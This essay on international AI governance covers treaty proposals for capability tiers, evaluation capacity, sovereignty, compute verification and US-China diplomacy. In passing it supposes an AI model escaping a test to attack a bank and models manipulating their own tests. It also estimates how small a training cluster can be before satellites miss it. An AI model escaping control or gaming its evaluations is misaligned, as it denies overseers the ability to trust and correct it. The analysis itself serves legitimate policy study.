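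An accepted test result may not apply to local use. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. Across five other languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts (9.3%), and the rate in Swahili was 10.7%. The test used machine translation and an automated grader, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between English and the other languages is too large to be due to chance. A Kenyan ministry that accepted the English result would have overestimated the model's safeguards in Swahili.

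Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with joint tests and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. That seems sensible, but it does little for a country left out of the joint tests.

Neighbouring countries could instead share an institute. If it had 36 staff, as many as the EU's model evaluation unit had in August, and each cost $100,000 a year, 18 members would each pay $200,000 a year, excluding computing costs. A regional institute might also persuade developers to grant access that no single member could get. But it would need rules for handling disagreements, and the host country could gain too much influence. In 2026, Singapore brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries for a red-teaming challenge, which produced useful evidence on regional languages but did not give the participants an institute of their own.

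Another possibility is to give countries without testers only the duties they can carry out. Malaysia, for example, could check who rents large data centres, protect any model weights stored there and report incidents. But it would still depend on others to tell it which models needed the strictest protection, and it would have no part in the decisions it enforced unless it could see the evidence and vote on the tiers.

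The fourth option is funded training. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries more time to comply and money to help them do it, and an AI scheme could do the same for testing duties. But countries may lose the ability to test when the funding ends. All 12 of the African projects ran on temporary grants, cloud credits or similar support. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing. Trained staff may also leave for much higher salaries abroad.

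Adan and colleagues want funding that lasts several years, dedicated computing, and authority for local institutes to choose what they test. They say each participant in a joint exercise should get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the exercise. In their African cases, groups that designed a test but didn't control its computing, data or model access had at most partial independence. This finding partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. But relying on others for these resources is still a practical problem, because a provider can let free credits expire.

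A small institute doesn't need to repeat everything AISI does. France's institute advises testers with few resources to first identify which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests. Kenya could focus on Swahili and local kinds of fraud, where British or American testers have less expertise. Other countries would then need Kenya's results too, which would make the dependence less one-sided.

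### Sovereignty and the fear of being locked out

Even with training and shared institutes, governments without frontier developers may suspect that tiers are meant to keep them behind, because countries that already have the technology would be setting strict rules for those that come later. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives it examined.

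*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) compares this fear with countries' experience under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many of them think they got too little. Stauffacher argues that no AI agreement will win broad support if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

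Whether a tier threatens a country's sovereignty depends on how the country defines it. Stauffacher distinguishes three meanings. Infrastructure sovereignty is control over data centres and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train leading models at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on data, content and the use of AI.

Infrastructure sovereignty is the easiest kind of sovereignty to combine with tiers. Governments have good reasons to want it. In June 2026, according to Stauffacher, strikes on large data centres in the Gulf disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Kenya could build its own data centres to guard against such disruption and still check who rents them.

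Countries also retain control over their own regulation if the common rules cover only extreme dangers, such as models that could help build biological weapons. Brazil would keep its own rules on privacy, schools and public services, and could be stricter than the shared minimum.

Stauffacher argues that the rules should depend on what a model can do, not on who built it, so that they bind American, Chinese and European developers equally. That is much fairer than a list of countries, but equal rules can still cost a newcomer more. An Indian company training its first frontier model would need expensive security from the start, whereas today's leaders grew for years without being required to have it. Helping newcomers pay for that security would be safer than exempting them.

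Stauffacher also argues that most countries don't need to train a frontier model. They can adapt open ones to their own languages, laws and health services at much lower cost, and share regional computing centres for larger projects. Switzerland has published the weights, data and training method of its Apertus model, and Chinese companies release several of their leading models with open weights. Qiao and colleagues go further by calling for international support for countries' own research, development and production.

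Governments are seeking influence over AI through different international efforts. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Ethiopia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Ethiopia's technology ministry called its membership a sign of commitment to international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two months later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

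It is hard to promise countries access through open models and also enforce a strict tier. If an open model could break into hospital networks without human help, a scheme would probably have to require that its weights stay private. Countries that had planned to adapt the model would then depend on a foreign company's servers, and that company's government could cut them off, as happened to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June. An exemption for essential uses, like the one in the ozone treaty, would give these countries more reason to accept the restriction.

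## Proposals for capability tiers in an international agreement

No treaty yet specifies what a country must do when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty are researchers' proposals for such a treaty. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, wants governments to write a common threshold into their own laws. Anthropic's chief executive and Microsoft have each proposed a national plan with an international part.

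### Four tiers and a joint laboratory

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention for AI, a treaty that states general aims and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. A safety protocol would sort AI systems by the global risk they pose, defined as the likelihood of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity.

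- Systems with negligible risk face no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk need a licence. National authorities issue it under common standards, which could include outside safety tests and enough security to keep determined hackers from the weights.
- Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run systems with tolerable risk, so that companies and countries don't cut corners in a race.
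- Nobody may develop a system with unacceptable risk until better safety methods exist.

A council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk each kind of system poses. The approach is modeled on nuclear power regulation, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. If the scientists disagree, the council should use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

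Suppose the council allows licensed development up to a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and three teams put a new model's risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. The model would go to the joint laboratory because the third team's estimate exceeds the limit. Developers would have a strong reason to pay for better science. But the most pessimistic team would nearly always decide the tier, so people would argue bitterly about which teams count as reasonable.

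The design allows for countries that can't test models. An international agency would accredit national licensing bodies, and would itself license and audit developers in countries that have no such body.

### A shared band of training compute

The Strategic Foresight Group's proposal is much less ambitious. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a "reference band" of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute. A model in or above the band would get extra scrutiny if it also showed capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

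The extra duties would require testing before release and prompt reporting of serious incidents, perhaps within 72 hours. They would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. Governments would apply the band through their own laws, without a central regulator.

A figure of about 10²⁶ FLOP already has some support. South Korea's AI law uses it as a reference point, a Chinese standards committee has a tier near the same level, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes something comparable.

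A range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute is easier to agree on than a single threshold, but a company needs to know where its duties start. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 293. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in roughly two years. Governments that picked different ends of the range could treat the same model very differently.

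The capability condition could also treat equally dangerous models differently. The first model able to break into a well-defended hospital would count as well beyond the state of the art, but a competitor's model that could do the same three months later might not.

### A treaty that can pause a model

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Most of the treaty's duties would apply from the beginning, and only the duty to pause is conditional. A network of national AI safety institutes would set and revise a training compute threshold. Above the threshold, public testers would examine a model repeatedly during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would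 have to make sure that development paused.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, by contrast, would move the most dangerous permitted work into such a laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold open. The earlier proposals they reviewed start regulating anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

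The proposed treaty is weakest where a model's risk is uncertain. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause begins when they determine that it does. Many frontier models would fall between these two findings, and the text leaves unclear what happens to them. The choice of testing institutes as judges is also a problem, because China, whose participation the treaty would need, is outside their existing network.

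### Two national plans with an international part

Amodei's plan of November 2026 outlines national legislation. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The White House had already persuaded six AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

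The plan would also bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to develop later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI from building one successor after another without human understanding.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself, which Lifland thinks would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up.

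In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps, after action by companies and by democracies. Lifland considers this the main flaw, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is only about seven months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), so the United States could delay by two months without losing its lead, but not by two years.

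Microsoft's December 2026 framework would require government testing and limit AI research according to how much of the work the AI does without human direction. For other dangerous capabilities, a law would set out the possible measures in advance, starting with demands for information, tests and safeguards, and could go as far as restrictions on computing power or stronger public control.

Microsoft's international proposals are more practical than Amodei's. Countries would make their test evidence comparable and accept each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent. They would also agree on minimum checks on who rents large amounts of computing power, name contact points for severe incidents, and hold joint exercises. Microsoft has an interest in common checks, since it rents out computing power in many countries and would rather follow one set of customer checks than dozens.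 Common checks are still sensible, because without them a customer turned away in Ireland could try a less strict company elsewhere.

| Proposal | How it sorts models | Who decides | Strictest measure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Estimated risk to the world | A council, advised by scientists | Nobody may develop the system | Treaty |
| Strategic Foresight Group | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and new capabilities | Each government | Testing before release, incident reports | Common threshold for national laws |
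| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute, then audits | AI safety institutes | Development pauses | Treaty |
| Amodei | Risk to the public, and a large gain in capability | A national government | The government blocks training or release | National plan with an international part |
| Microsoft | Capability, and autonomy in AI research | Each government | Limits on computing, or public control | National plan with an international part |

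### How small a hidden cluster can be

A limit on training works only if inspectors can find the computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines the "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a policy stops being effective. This concept is close to the lower bound that the Stanford researchers drew for supercomputers in 1995. Barten also co-wrote the conditional treaty.

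Enforcement requires monitoring the chips in known facilities, making sure new chips go to such facilities, and finding undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if a dangerous model needs far fewer chips than today. Inspectors can track each chip, and very few companies can make them. The search for undeclared chips would become infeasible much sooner as the number of chips needed falls.

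A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large water-cooled plant that looks unusual on a building that size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

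Sales records help but have gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after more work, so nobody can entirely rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000. The satellite figure is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would make hiding easier if people could train dangerous models on them.

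Suppose that in December 2026 a hacking ability takes 100 days of training on 100,000 H100s, or about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed above. If the compute needed for it halves every year, the number of years until a smaller cluster is enough equals the base-2 logarithm of the reduction in cluster size, so a tenfold reduction takes 3.3 years. The last column uses the faster rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which the compute needed falls to a third.

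| H100s needed | What an inspector would see | Years if compute halves annually | Years if it falls to a third annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant visible to satellites | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | A container | 10.0 | 6.3 |

If the number of chips needed for training halved every year, satellite detection would become unreliable soon after the spring of 2030. A group that trained for 400 days instead of 100 could reach that point earlier, because it would need a quarter of the chips and could get down to 10,000 in 1.3 years.

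A fixed compute threshold would become outdated while satellites could still detect the clusters used for training. If governments set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and never changed it, then after about 1.8 years a developer could reach the restricted capability without crossing it. The cluster would still contain some 29,000 H100s, so inspectors could find it easily but would have no reason to stop the training. Regularly lowering the threshold would fix this, at least until the clusters became too small to find.

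### The months before an open copy

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a training cluster. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated a longer lag for hacking. These are averages over many tests, so an open model could match a particular ability sooner or later than that.

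If open-weight models continue to trail by the lag estimated for cyber capabilities, one able to beat AISI's Zero Energy network would arrive in June or July 2027. Placing GPT-6.2 Astra in a strict tier could not prevent that, but it could give defenders a head start.

For example, suppose a closed model enters a treaty's strict tier in January. Governments spend that month testing it and warning one another. In February and March, the makers of widely used software use it to find flaws in their own code and write fixes. Hospitals, banks and power companies then have from April to the end of June to install them. An organisation that normally takes a year to update its systems would still be exposed in July, so the tier would have to trigger duties for defenders as well as limits on the developer. Microsoft recommends using this interval for such fixes, and for stronger checks on synthetic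 DNA customers and the sequences they order.

A strict tier might also lengthen the interval a little, because developers who distil a stronger model need its answers and would get far fewer from a model available only to vetted defenders. The tier would not slow an open-weight developer that makes its own discoveries.

Six months is very little time for diplomacy. Even under the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure, a new limit normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens when a model enters the strict tier.

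### Checking what members do

The simplest checks use records that governments already collect. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial data as the most feasible method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally monitoring built into the chips. They also want cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses.

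Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system. Officials would follow each new AI chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored building, where tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show what it is doing. A developer would declare its training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the work to check the result. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they would switch them off.

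These measures could show how much computing power a developer used and whether it ran the program it had declared, but not whether the finished model can hack a hospital. A tier based on capability requires testing the model, and good testing may need access to the weights. The United States would have to give Chinese experts access to its strongest models, or accept results from testers whom Beijing also trusts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address this problem or say what should happen to a country caught cheating.

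The evaluators in Amodei's plan might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to believe an American organisation's report on an American company. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) raises this objection and argues that perfect verification is impossible anyway. The aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that obeying is in each side's interest. This sounds achievable for a secret data centre with 100,000 chips, but much harder for a finished model, which a state could copy onto a few disks and test in a basement.

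### Agreements that members may leave

A country is more likely to join an agreement it can leave, but its rivals then have to worry that it will. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer as precedents for a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute. None of those treaties sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose, but most have provisions for members that want to leave early.

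Many arms control treaties let a member withdraw over "extraordinary events" if it gives notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

Finke recommends that the cap last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

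Choosing good conditions for lifting the cap is difficult. A period without serious AI incidents, for instance, would be easy to check, but it would provide little evidence about the stronger models that the cap had prevented, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. If the cap had a fixed end date, companies would spend the last year preparing to race.

A member could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose this period to let members respond before an outsider could catch up, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. But by METR's latest estimate, the length of task that AI can handle more than doubles in that time. A member could also finish building its data centre before giving notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

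Limits based directly on capability might not need relaxation conditions, because they would restrict only the dangerous models. But Finke prefers a compute cap for now, because nobody has a definition of capability levels that companies and states could not evade.

### What governments have accepted so far

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House announced both, and Beijing did not comment immediately. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports.

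The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated the phrase about human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

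On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but accepted no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

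Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

None of these steps assigns a model to a tier or requires a government to act on test results. The incident channel and the shared alerts come closest to the international part of Microsoft's proposal, and they could be useful soon. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, the US government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident.

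### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

The case for starting with the United States and China is that most of the leading developers are there, and neither country will slow down alone for long. Wagman thinks they could cooperate without agreeing on privacy, censorship or military AI, because both would suffer if they lost control of a system that could copy itself or cause a biological disaster. The two governments would agree beforehand on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, or models getting better at manipulating their tests. Both would slow or pause specified kinds of development when the signs appeared.

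Wagman's warning signs could work as a tier boundary that applies before anyone builds a dangerous model. But many of them would be visible only inside AI companies, so each government would again depend on the other's honesty. Other countries might also see the deal as two rivals dividing up a technology that everyone else needs.

Amodei would start with companies and democratic governments, though he says the steps needn't happen strictly in order. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also think a core group could adopt their protocol before it applies to everyone. Such a coalition could begin with testing institutes that already work together, and it would have great power over hardware. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of those chips, and three South Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. Members could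 also restrict trade with outsiders, as in the ozone treaty.

A coalition without China would still leave out at least 1.1 million AI chips, by Epoch AI's count, and the Chinese companies that release the strongest open-weight models. The coalition could delay China's next training run, but Chinese developers would not respect the tiers it assigned to their models.

The case for including all states rests partly on fairness. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process for decisions about risks that everyone bears. There is also a practical reason, which becomes stronger as developers need smaller clusters. A developer that needs 100,000 chips has few countries to choose from, but one that needs 1,000 could set up in almost any country that stayed outside the treaty.

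Universal agreement would be slow. The ozone treaty took about two decades to include every country, even with working substitutes for the chemicals it restricted and a fund to help countries comply. Some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed doubt that any AI treaty is feasible soon and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions.

A United Nations treaty would also need a separate arrangement for Taiwan, whose factories produce most of the chips that member states would want to track. Taiwan is not a UN member, and Beijing would object if Taiwan signed as a state.
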